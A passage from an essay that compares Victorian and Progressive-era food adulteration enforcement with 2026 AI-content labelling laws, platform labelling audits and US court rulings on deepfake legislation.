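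A dealer could expect to go much longer than that without a visit. Camberwell's inspectors took about three milk samples a fortnight in the whole parish, or 78 a year. If the parish had 150 milk sellers and inspectors chose among them at random, they would test each seller about once every two years. In that time, a shop selling 20 gallons a day could make more than £90 by watering its milk.

Frank Teed, Camberwell's public analyst and probably the same man who later worked for the City, did a similar calculation with figures from a single year, apparently around 1890. He estimated that the parish's residents lost £20,250 a year by paying for adulterated milk. The magistrates' fines totalled £30 7s, an average of £1 3s 4d for each adulterated sample. According to the Medical Officer of Health for Camberwell, Teed concluded that it was "absurd to think that adulteration will cease" on those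 terms. His estimate is rough, but even a tenth of it would be more than sixty times the fines.

Teed asked for larger fines and more samples. The Local Government Board recommended at least one sample a year for every thousand people, and Camberwell took less than half that number. Teed had no financial motive for asking, because the parish paid a lower fee for each sample after the first 200.

Magistrates were also inconsistent. Another London Medical Officer of Health reported court results for 1895 that included a £20 fine for milk with 32 per cent of its fat missing and a £3 fine for milk with 33 per cent added water. Someone who sold butter containing 60 per cent foreign fat paid five shillings.

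The 1899 Act raised the maximum fine to £50 for a second offence and £100 for any later one. A £100 fine would have exceeded the £90 gain in the Camberwell example, but the average fine shows that magistrates rarely came close to the maximum. The Local Government Board had already written that "the only way to extinguish adulteration is by rendering it unprofitable".

One likely reason so many dealers stopped adulterating milk is that a conviction could lose them customers or a contract with a large dairy, on top of the fine and court costs. Atkins argues that publicity and a few over-zealous analysts made most dairymen less willing to take risks in the 1870s. Dairymen may also have overestimated their chances of being caught. And as customers came to want good milk, some dealers found that they could earn more by selling it whole.

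### Enforcement in the United States

Only half of American states' pure food laws named an agency to enforce them, a problem similar to that of Britain's idle councils.

The federal Bureau of Chemistry, which enforced the 1906 Act and later became the FDA, was small for a national market. Time magazine reported the government's 12,000th seizure and prosecution under the Act, which involved 400 cases of eggs, some of them rotten. Time was founded in 1923, so the government had averaged no more than about 750 seizures and prosecutions a year. In England and Wales, analysts condemned 4,031 samples of milk alone in 1904, though not all led to a prosecution.

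The agency could not deter many firms, so it had to offer them benefits. Law (2006), in *How do Regulators Regulate?*, argues that enforcement from 1907 to 1938 worked only where officials could certify the quality of a firm's products or help the firm improve it. For example, investigators helped manufacturers make canned food, poultry products and food colourings more reliable.

Shrimp packers on the Gulf coast received certification under a 1934 amendment. Shrimp packed under the agency's supervision carried the words "Production supervised by the U.S. Food and Drug Administration". Unlike the serial numbers on food packets after 1906, this label described something officials had done. Certification gave honest packers a way to stand out from competitors and gave the agency access to their factories.

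This approach depends on firms that want a good reputation. It could do little about patent medicine sellers, who had nothing to gain from an honest test and could be hard to find. Law and Libecap conclude that effective enforcement was unlikely when an industry did not benefit from it.

The federal agency that controlled livestock disease had stronger powers. It could restrict the movement of animals between states and condemn them without paying their owners. *Understanding the Rise of Regulation during the Progressive Era* (Law, 2024) cites an estimate by Olmstead and Rhode that eliminating the cattle disease Texas fever brought benefits 9 to 20 times the costs. Controlling disease differs from catching fraud, but packers had also been selling meat from sick animals to people who could not tell.

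It is unclear how much federal inspection reduced food adulteration overall. Law and Libecap point out that few scholars have studied the Act's effects systematically, and there seems to be no American equivalent of the British data series on failed samples.

### Did buyers trust their food again?

The main evidence that trust recovered in Britain is that people drank more milk. Atkins thinks that milk's image began to improve in the 1870s and that this must have contributed to the rise in consumption. Atkins also credits government action with helping people stop accepting watered milk as unavoidable.

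Consumption is a poor measure of trust, though, because people also buy more milk when they have more money or when railways bring more of it to town. Atkins's later study, *White Poison* (1992), calls knowledge of how consumption varied "at best fragmentary".

Demand grew rapidly in the 1880s and 1890s, before most of the improvement in London's milk. In the London district of St Giles, the *Annual report for the year ending 25th March 1897* used an estimate that each person drank 15 gallons a year. In the same year, 18.5 per cent of the district's milk samples were adulterated. If consumption does reflect trust, many Londoners trusted their milk while it was still often adulterated.

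Prices would be better evidence, because a growing price gap between good and doubtful milk would suggest that buyers had learned to tell sellers apart. But the premium that Atkins describes went to farmers whose buyers could test the milk. Nobody seems to have shown that ordinary families paid more for milk from a dealer they trusted.

In the United States, the shrimp label is modest evidence of trust in inspectors, since packers would have had little use for it unless they expected shoppers or shopkeepers to believe it. In his study of the state food laws, Law used prices and consumption to explain why states passed the laws, but he did not measure what buyers believed afterwards.

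Opinion from the time suggests that many British buyers still relied on misleading signs long after inspection became routine. The *British Food Journal* (1908) complained that poorer customers thought milk was genuine only if it was cream-coloured, so dealers dyed it. In Lewisham, south London, 77 per cent of milk samples contained colouring in 1906. The share had fallen to 22 per cent by 1913, but the government had banned artificial colouring in 1912, so the drop does not show that customers had stopped judging milk by its colour.

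Inspectors had also looked mainly for added water and missing fat, so a milk sample could pass and still be unsafe. More than 40 per cent of the samples one chemist examined between 1893 and 1898 contained boric acid, a preservative that kept old milk from tasting sour. Preservatives did not kill all the harmful bacteria, and the government banned their use only in 1912. A family that trusted its milk in 1900 was probably right that it contained little added water, but could easily have been wrong about its freshness.

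## What do AI labelling laws require, and who checks?

By December 2026, laws in the European Union, California, China, India and South Korea required companies to mark or label at least some AI-generated content. None of these laws requires officials to test a minimum number of posts or pictures, so much of the evidence on compliance comes from journalists.

### The European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark AI-generated sound, images, video and text in a form that software can read. Organizations that use these systems must visibly label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. For example, if a property company advertises its flats with an AI-generated picture that shows a flooded high street as dry, the image generator's maker must mark the file and the property company must add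 a visible label.

The exemptions are wide. People using AI privately do not have to label anything, and a tool that only helps with standard editing does not have to mark its output. An obviously satirical or artistic deepfake needs only a discreet notice. AI-written text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, so an unlabelled newspaper article may still be AI-written.

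Article 50 also puts no duty on a platform that only hosts other people's posts. The maker of an image generator must mark its images, but Article 50 does not stop a social network from removing the mark when it compresses an image.

These duties began on 2 August 2026. They are easy to confuse with the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which were due on the same day but were postponed to December 2027, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delayed only one part of Article 50, giving providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August until 2 December to start marking their output. The duty is therefore only a few days old for those systems.

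Kazempourradi and colleagues point out that the Act does not name a marking technique or set a performance threshold. An inspector who finds that a mark survives in 70 per cent of compressed copies therefore has no official figure to compare that result with, much as public analysts had no legal minimum standard for milk before 1901.

In June, the European Commission announced a voluntary code of practice that fills part of this gap (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Its two sections cover marking by providers and labelling by users. By 18 November, 266 organizations had signed at least one section, according to the European Commission (2026), which describes signing as a way to "guarantee and demonstrate compliance". That seems too strong, because according to the amending regulation's preamble, such codes have limited legal effect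 and create no presumption that signatories comply.

Signing the code affects how officials check a company. In *How to sign the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the European Commission promises that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code.

### California

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024, to take effect on 1 January 2026. An amendment, the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025), moved the date to 2 August. The Act covers images, video and audio, but not text. Providers must embed provenance information in what their systems make and offer a free public tool for checking whether a file came from their systems.

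The Act at first covered only AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that a further amendment, SB 1000, removed this threshold on 30 September with immediate effect. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, written before the bill passed, says it would also drop the requirement that providers offer users a visible label. Without a visible label, most viewers will depend on platforms to show them the hidden information.

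California's AI transparency law does not apply to large platforms until 1 January 2027, or to makers of cameras and other recording devices until 2028, according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). The law took effect on 2 August, a day later than that title states. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that the Act gives private citizens no right to sue, so only public authorities can take an offender to court. The 2024 text set a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counted each day as a separate violation.

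Other states are following. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Drives States to Act as Federal Rules Lag* lists a similar law in Utah and one in Washington that takes effect on 1 February 2027.

### China, India and South Korea

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in force since 1 September 2025, set the most detailed rules for platforms. AI services must add a hidden label to the file's metadata and, where content could confuse the public, a label that people can see or hear. Platforms must check uploads for the hidden label and tell viewers when they find it. If there is no hidden label but the uploader has declared using AI, the platform must label the content as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI.

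China's labelling measures require people who post AI content to declare it, and forbid anyone to remove or forge a label. Users can obtain a file without a visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the service must then keep a record for at least six months. Penalties for violations come from other laws.

India's amended internet rules took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover realistic synthetic sound, pictures and video, but not routine good-faith editing. AI services must add a prominent label and, where feasible, permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether a post is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools and label the post if it is. A platform that doesn't risks losing its protection from liability for what its users post.

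South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It applies to businesses that provide AI products or services, not to people who only use them. These businesses must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label its output, with a clear notice on deepfakes. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, but the government said it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

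| Law | AI companies | Platforms | People who publish AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Mark output | No duty under Article 50 if they only host posts | Label deepfakes and some text, if acting professionally |
| California | Embed provenance data and offer a checking tool | Show provenance data from January 2027 | No duty |
| China | Add visible and hidden labels | Check uploads and label them | Declare AI content |
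| India | Add labels and metadata | Large platforms ask, check and label | Declare AI content on large platforms |
| South Korea | Tell users and label output | No duty unless they provide AI | No duty |

### What happened to test posts

Independent audits suggest that labelling laws that leave out platforms have a serious gap. In a 2025 Washington Post test, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, no platform kept the Content Credentials on a fake video. Only YouTube indicated that the video was not real, and viewers had to open the description to see the notice.

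*Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering* (Mantzarlis and Dutta, 2025) describes a larger test by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Over three weeks, Mantzarlis and Dutta published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33 per cent. Pinterest did best, at 55 per cent. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others, while Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators.

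The results were better five months later. For *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Mantzarlis (2026) made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on the same five platforms.

| Platform | Share of AI content labelled, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

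Every platform except Instagram had improved since October. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, so its true rate for this kind of picture was probably between 9 and 22 per cent. The sample was small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

Some failures came from companies using different kinds of mark. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), by the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything made with OpenAI's tools. But Instagram labelled some pictures from Meta's generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Meta had marked them in an ordinary metadata field and apparently had not added Content Credentials, although it helps to run C2PA, the group that develops the standard behind them.

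Four months after the audit, Meta announced that it would sign the EU code. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026) presents the decision as a continuation of the company's labelling work since February 2024. Instagram's results are a good reason to judge such commitments by testing posts.

These audits tested easy cases, because the content came from well-known companies that had promised to mark it rather than from people trying to deceive. The published results also do not show how often the platforms wrongly labelled genuine photographs. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's Act, told Indicator that the results showed the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". Harris has an interest in arguing for legislation, but the companies did not dispute the first audit's findings.

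### Missing detectors

In August 2026 Indicator and WITNESS, a human rights organization, checked whether 13 AI companies offered a public tool for identifying content made with their own AI. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven seemed to have none. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognized all the test images from its own generator.

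The seven companies may have been breaking California's law, which already required companies of their size to provide a public detection tool. It was less clear whether they were breaking European law. The AI Act requires content to be detectable, but the promise to provide a detector comes from the voluntary code. Systems already on the market also had until December to comply.

Only six of the 13 companies were on the Commission's list of providers that had signed the code by 18 November: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The other seven were Adobe, ElevenLabs, HeyGen, Midjourney, Suno, TikTok and the maker of Grok. A company missing from the list may still mark its content, as Adobe does with Content Credentials. But monitoring only signatories would miss some of the best-known generators.

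### What platforms do voluntarily

Deezer does much more checking than these laws require. It labels the fully AI-generated tracks that its detector finds and keeps them out of its recommendations. Listeners can also filter them out. Like the large dairies that tested their farmers' milk, Deezer has a commercial reason to check, because fraudsters use such tracks to collect royalties.

Advertising gives platforms a similar opportunity, because they know who is paying. Compare the Cloud's *Seven platforms, one rule* reports that since 1 June 2026 Meta has scanned every advertisement on Facebook and Instagram and labelled AI-generated images and video, and advertisers cannot opt out. In July, Google added a panel that explains how an advertisement was made. Platforms treat ordinary posts less consistently. Pinterest lets people ask to see less AI content, according to PYMNTS's *Social Media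 Overhaul Platforms to Separate AI Content*, while Reddit leaves the rules to each community.

TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. That total does not show how many videos TikTok missed. In the March audit, it failed to label about two-thirds of the AI-generated videos.

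### What has happened to offenders

Platforms have punished some people who post AI content. In January 2026 YouTube removed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under its policy on inauthentic content, according to Compare the Cloud. In February it banned six more and stopped four from earning money after a report on fake courtroom videos, according to Indicator's *AI labels*. The February case resembles *The Lancet*'s campaign because outsiders did the testing and named the offenders.

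Official penalties are harder to assess. China's internet regulator reported in June 2025 that the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products and removed about 960,000 items. Missing labels were only one of its targets, and the campaign began before the labelling measures took effect, so these totals are weak evidence of how well the measures work.

Companies in the EU have had to mark the output of older systems only since 2 December, so there has been no time to punish one for failing to do so. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, must send a company its preliminary findings before it rules that the company broke the law. It can also end a case by making the company's promises to comply legally binding. If it finds a breach, it must publish the company's name and any penalty.

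### How the laws compare with food inspection

Britain's food laws gained compulsory sampling, strict liability and a central authority that could act when councils did not, but fines mostly stayed below what sellers earned by cheating. The table shows how the AI laws fare on all four tests.

| Law | Compulsory official sampling | Liability without proof of intent | Penalties above the gain | Central body that can step in |
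|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No | Yes | Possibly, for large companies | Only for some companies |
| California | No | For AI companies, but not for platforms that remove marks | Unclear | Yes |
| China | No fixed number | Yes | Depends on other laws | Yes |
| India | No, but large platforms must check uploads | Partly | Possibly | National enforcement |
| South Korea | No | Yes | No, for large companies | National enforcement |

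Sampling is the clearest gap. The EU's AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, demand access to its systems and charge an offender for the cost of the investigation. But it has no duty to test whether AI-generated content carries the required marks. The amending regulation requires in general terms that the Office receive "adequate resources", but sets no budget for such tests. Fábrega and colleagues, who studied 43 American and European bills and laws, argue that governments may need to support independent testing of whether the marks work.

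Testing the largest companies would not take many people. British inspectors took one food sample for every 330 people in 1909. At that rate, today's EU would need about 1.4 million samples a year. Britain needed so many because food came from thousands of small shops. A few companies make the most popular AI generators, and 1,000 test pictures from each would measure the share with readable marks to within about 3 percentage points. At five minutes a picture, one person could test Indicator's 13 companies in less than a year. Checking the many advertisers and websites that use the generators would be much harder.

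Strict liability in food law also applied to shopkeepers, even if someone else had adulterated the goods they sold. Article 50 applies to the company that provides the AI system and the organization that uses it, so a website that republishes somebody else's unlabelled deepfake probably has no duty to label it. California's 2025 amendment covers large platforms, but forbids them only from "knowingly" removing provenance data. British prosecutors had great trouble proving what a seller knew, and a platform whose software removes the data automatically could also claim that it didn't know. A platform's knowledge is also relevant under India's rules.

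The EU's maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. If the company expects marking to cost 1 per cent of turnover, or €100 million a year, leaving content unmarked is cheaper on average unless the chance of the maximum fine is above one in three each year. If the company then defied an order to comply, further penalties could reach about €1.4 million a day.

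For small companies, the maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts. A website with a turnover of €200,000 risks a fine of at most €6,000. If hiding its use of AI raises its yearly profit by more than that, it would still make more money by hiding it, even if it were fined the maximum every year.

California's penalty could be small or large, depending on how a court counts violations. At $5,000 a day, a company would pay about $1.8 million a year, far less than a gain of $100 million. If a court counted each unmarked picture as a separate violation, the penalty would reach $100 million after 20,000 pictures.

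The EU's central enforcer, the AI Office, is responsible for AI systems that companies build on their own models, with some exceptions, and for those inside very large platforms and search engines. A national authority that suspects one of these companies of breaking the rules can ask the Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. But the regulation gives the Office no power to take over when a national authority neglects the advertisers and websites in its own country. Several national authorities may be slow to start, since the regulation's preamble gives delays in setting them up as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

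## Where does the comparison with food break down?

Food reformers could measure much of the fraud they were fighting, most buyers wanted it stopped, and inspectors could visit the sellers' shops. These advantages are weaker or missing for false content online. American judges have also blocked several laws against political deepfakes, for reasons that would not have protected a dealer selling adulterated milk. But some of these differences are smaller than they look, because food reform was messier than this summary suggests.

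### No instrument measures truth

By the 1890s a chemist could measure the fat in milk within minutes. Nobody has a similar test for truth. The tools for checking media test something other than truth, as four pictures of the flooded high street show.

| Picture | Made by AI? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the flood with the right date | No | Yes |
| Photograph of last year's flood, captioned "this week" | No | No |
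| AI-drawn map of the streets that flooded, based on council records | Yes | Yes |
| AI-generated picture of a flood that never happened | Yes | No |

A flawless provenance record shows only how a post was made, which can be a poor guide to whether it is true. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 posts are false and that 24 of those contain AI-generated material, the share Science Feedback found on TikTok. Suppose also that a fifth of the 900 true posts contain some. A perfect AI detector would flag 204 posts, of which 24 (12 per cent) would be false. Of the 796 posts it passed, 76 (just under 10 per cent) would be false. Knowing exactly which posts contain AI-generated material would therefore give a reader almost no help in deciding which ones to believe.

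Susser and colleagues argue that how content was made looks like a narrow technical question, so asking it lets people avoid harder questions about which institutions to trust and what content to remove.

Under the 1875 Act, courts judged whether food was what the buyer had asked for, which meant comparing a product with a claim. Chemists did not measure whether milk was good, and milk full of boric acid could pass a test for fat. People can also compare media with claims. For example, if a photo is said to show the high street flooded on Tuesday, they can ask the council whether it flooded that day.

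This reply has limits. Chemists learned what genuine milk contains by testing hundreds of thousands of samples, but each news event happens only once, so there is no reference standard to compare a new picture of a flood with. Checking the picture also couldn't settle whether the official's neglect caused the flood.

### Some readers want the falsehood

Few people wanted chalk in their milk, but some readers seem to want stories that flatter their own side, whether or not the stories are true.

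Two experiments described earlier suggest this. In the first, Aslett and colleagues' reliability ratings had no detectable average effect on what people read, though the ratings should have helped anyone who was visiting unreliable sites by mistake. In the second, politicians gained support by falsely denying a scandal, even though the denials didn't consistently make people disbelieve it.

Other results suggest that many people do care whether what they read is true. Corrections on X reduced sharing, though some people may have held back only to avoid embarrassment. The ratings may also have helped the heaviest readers of low-quality news. None of these studies measured demand directly. A better test would offer readers a choice between a pleasing falsehood and an unwelcome truth, and tell them which was which.

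Food buyers, too, were partly responsible for adulteration, since many preferred coloured milk and dyed tea. But the harm from yellow milk fell mostly on the families who preferred it, whereas someone who enjoys a false story about a candidate may also vote based on it and share it with others.

Labels and provenance records can therefore help readers who believe a false post by mistake, but they will do little for readers who don't mind that it is false. With those readers, a platform would achieve more by recommending false posts less often or refusing to pay the people who make them.

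### Sellers without shops

Some food swindlers were hard to catch too. The Appendix's *The Appearance of Being Earnest* follows Alfred Paraf, a French chemist who sold a calico dye in Glasgow in the 1860s. The colour soon wore off, but by then Paraf was back in France. He then went to New York, where he passed off Mège-Mouriès's margarine patent as his own and persuaded investors to start a company. By the time they found out, he was in San Francisco setting up another. The New York investors bought the rights to the real patent and renamed their company.

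Paraf could still be recognized when he moved, however. When he landed in Chile in 1876, the authorities already knew of him and detained him for questioning, and three years later a court sentenced him to five years in a penal colony. Someone who posts fakes under a false name can replace a lost account within hours, from a country whose police have no interest in the matter.

American states had difficulty regulating food companies in other states. Congress could solve that with a federal law, but no legislature has jurisdiction over the whole internet.

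British law also held the shopkeeper responsible. The shopkeeper had a fixed address, even if the person who had watered the milk was impossible to find. Large platforms are easy to locate too, and China and India already make them check what people upload.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is an obstacle to this approach in the United States because it protects platforms from liability for what their users post. California's AB 2655 would have required social media platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election. Federal judge John Mendez struck it down in August 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). According to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California’s Election Deepfake Ban*, the decision rested entirely on Section 230 and did not address free speech. Congress could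 remove this obstacle by amending Section 230, but the free speech arguments would remain unresolved.

Copying the shopkeeper's strict liability in full would also be a mistake. Suppose a platform earns a penny from each post and pays a £100 fine for each fake it shows. It would save money by deleting any post with more than a one in 10,000 chance of being fake. In the earlier table of detectors, even the pictures that Gemini passed had a 2 per cent chance of being AI-generated when such pictures were rare. A platform facing these fines would delete almost everything strangers posted, including the witness's genuine footage.

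A milder rule could penalize platforms that remove provenance records or ignore reports, and inspectors could use test posts to check for both. This would be closer to the British warranty defence, which protected shopkeepers who had taken sensible precautions.

### What a government may forbid

Selling watered milk is close to ordinary fraud, because the dealer takes money for something the customer does not get. The First Amendment to the US Constitution does not protect ordinary fraud, but it does protect many other lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honours. The law professor Eugene Volokh told The Washington Times (2024) that a statement does not lose First Amendment protection just because it is false, though protecting lies as fully as the truth would be a further step.

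Courts apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict political speech because of its content. The government must show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that nothing less restrictive would work.

California's AB 2839 failed that test. The law covered realistic fake audio and video likely to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election, and it let anyone who received such a fake sue. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement imitating Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law, as did the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist. In August 2025 Mendez struck this law down too, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

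Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California had a compelling reason to act, but he objected to how the law was written. It punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. He also found it vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and anger others, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm the candidate. When the judge asked whether the law covered the Harris parody, California's lawyer took no position.

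The ruling on labels matters most for the comparison with food. AB 2839 allowed parody if it carried a notice that it had been manipulated, but the required lettering was so large that it would often have filled the screen. Mendez held that this was compelled speech and wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke". American governments have more freedom to require labels on goods for sale, but that freedom has limits. Mendez cited an earlier ruling against a San Francisco warning that would have covered a fifth of each drinks advertisement.

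Judges elsewhere have reached similar conclusions. A federal judge permanently blocked a Hawaii law that made it a crime to recklessly spread deceptive media about candidates without a clear disclaimer, a decision Calvert (2026) supports in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*. In September 2026, a judge found that a Montana law probably violated the First Amendment, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). That law required a disclaimer on AI-generated advertisements that ran within 60 days of an election and were meant to injure a candidate's reputation or deceive voters.

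These rulings are narrow. The Montana order protects only one former legislator and his political committee (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The AB 2839 order also covers only the people who sued, and California has appealed. The opposing brief, Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees*, is dated March 2026. X Corp.'s challenge to a Minnesota deepfake law is also undecided, and the state says the company faces no credible threat of prosecution (Law360, *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*).

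The judges in California and Hawaii thought governments could rely on counter-speech, meaning fact-checks, public education and their own factual statements. Mendez mentioned evidence that Community Notes already works at scale. This seems too optimistic, because notes often arrive after a post has spread. California's expert made the same point about speed but did not persuade the judge.

Laws aimed at a specific injury have a better chance in court. Minnesota can fine technology companies whose tools let users create nude images of real people. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal judge to suspend the law, and the judge refused in September 2026 (MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026)). His order referred to the "undisputed harm" from the technology (Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026)). The case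 continues, so the law could still be struck down.

Mendez suggested that California could also ban demonstrably false statements about when, where and how to vote. But courts can limit even laws on election lies. In August 2026 a federal appeals court exempted only one campaign group from Minnesota's election misinformation law (Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026)).

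It is less clear how courts would treat California's AI Transparency Act, which requires companies to put provenance data in their systems' output. A hidden mark added by a manufacturer looks more like a food label than like a caption on someone's joke, so the Act may fare better in court than AB 2839 did.

Governments outside the United States often have more room to act, but letting officials decide what is true carries the same danger everywhere. Mendez quoted an older Supreme Court opinion that "every person must be his own watchman for truth", because the country's founders did not trust the government with the job. Somerset House was an official judge with no obvious stake in the price of milk, and it was still wrong about milk for a long time. An official who ruled on claims about the government's own conduct would have a large stake in the answer.

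### Witnesses, dissidents and old phones

An editor would want a photograph's provenance record to show the time, the place and the camera model. But if the picture shows soldiers firing on a crowd, the same details could help the police find the person who took it. Leaving out the photographer's name may not prevent this. If a phone signs every picture with the same key, anyone who finds a signed holiday photograph posted under the owner's name can link it to the anonymous one.

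C2PA tried to protect people's privacy by letting them remove details such as location, but its critics showed that forgers can exploit this. Privacy and security may conflict less than this suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, by the same critics, proposes using additional signatures to handle such removals and suggests that this would work better than leaving part of the file unprotected.

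Exclusion is harder to fix. Susser and colleagues point out that checkers could deter people from stripping out signed records only by treating a missing record as suspicious, so every genuine picture would need one. Suppose 100 people film the shooting and ten have phones that sign their videos. The other 90 would become less believable through no fault of their own, and they would probably be poorer on average than the ten. The American margarine licence similarly disadvantaged small grocers.

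A trusted publisher can help with both problems. A newspaper could receive the original privately, check it, remove anything that identifies the witness and sign the published version itself. Readers would then rely on the newspaper's name, and the witness could stay anonymous and use any phone. This would not help a witness who cannot get a trusted newspaper to reply.

### Who gets to say what is pure

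Many American newspapers denounced margarine. The Washington Post called it an "atrocious insult to modern civilization", according to The Appendix, and another paper called it the most gigantic swindle of the time. By the late twentieth century, manufacturers were boasting that people could not tell it from butter. Dairy farmers complained about a real fraud, the sale of margarine as butter, but they also wanted to be rid of a cheaper rival.

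Complaints about AI content can mix motives in the same way. Musicians, illustrators and reporters have a real grievance when generated work takes their audience. They would also gain from rules that made generated work hard to sell, even to buyers who knew it was generated and liked it. Companies that sell signing cameras would gain if editors stopped trusting unsigned pictures.

A commercial motive doesn't make a rule bad. According to Law and Libecap, cattlemen and local butchers supported the Meat Inspection Act of 1891 because they hoped it would hold back the big Chicago packers. The packers supported it too, because inspected meat was easier to sell abroad.

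Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt in August 2026, argues that the EU has already made the margarine mistake, though he doesn't use that comparison. He was writing just after the AI company Anthropic explained how it watermarks its models' text to comply with the AI Act. Masnick thinks the Act addresses a threat that never really materialized, and that it will mostly burden people who use AI properly.

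The first claim is too strong, given how much AI-generated material Science Feedback found in false posts on TikTok. The second is more plausible, because a propagandist can pick a model that adds no mark, while someone who uses AI to tidy up a report written in their second language ends up with marked text.

The effect of a mark on AI content depends largely on how people use it. Germany's rule that margarine must contain sesame oil helped chemists and did not stop anyone from buying margarine. A hidden watermark could be equally harmless. But if an employer rejects every marked job application, or a platform hides every marked picture, the mark would work more like the margarine tax. A rule against passing off AI work as something else would avoid this because it would not restrict openly declared AI work.

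### Decades and months

Legislators have been quicker this time. Congress began taxing margarine more than a decade after it reached American shops, while the EU's marking rules began to apply less than four years after ChatGPT's release.

AI changes much faster than food did. Cows gave broadly the same milk in 1914 as in 1875, so the chemists' measurements stayed useful for decades, but an AI detector can fail as soon as a new model appears. Courts are slow by comparison. The dispute over AB 2839 began with a parody from the 2024 campaign. Mendez first blocked the law in October 2024, and lawyers were still filing briefs 17 months later.

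Fast change also makes some mistakes easier to correct. C2PA has already adopted some of its critics' suggestions, and most platforms improved their labelling between Indicator's two tests. By contrast, Somerset House took nearly twenty years to raise its minimum for fat.

Lawmakers can allow for this by requiring a result instead of a particular technique, as Article 50 of the AI Act does. Such a rule will not go out of date when the next model is released, though inspectors still need a number to test against.
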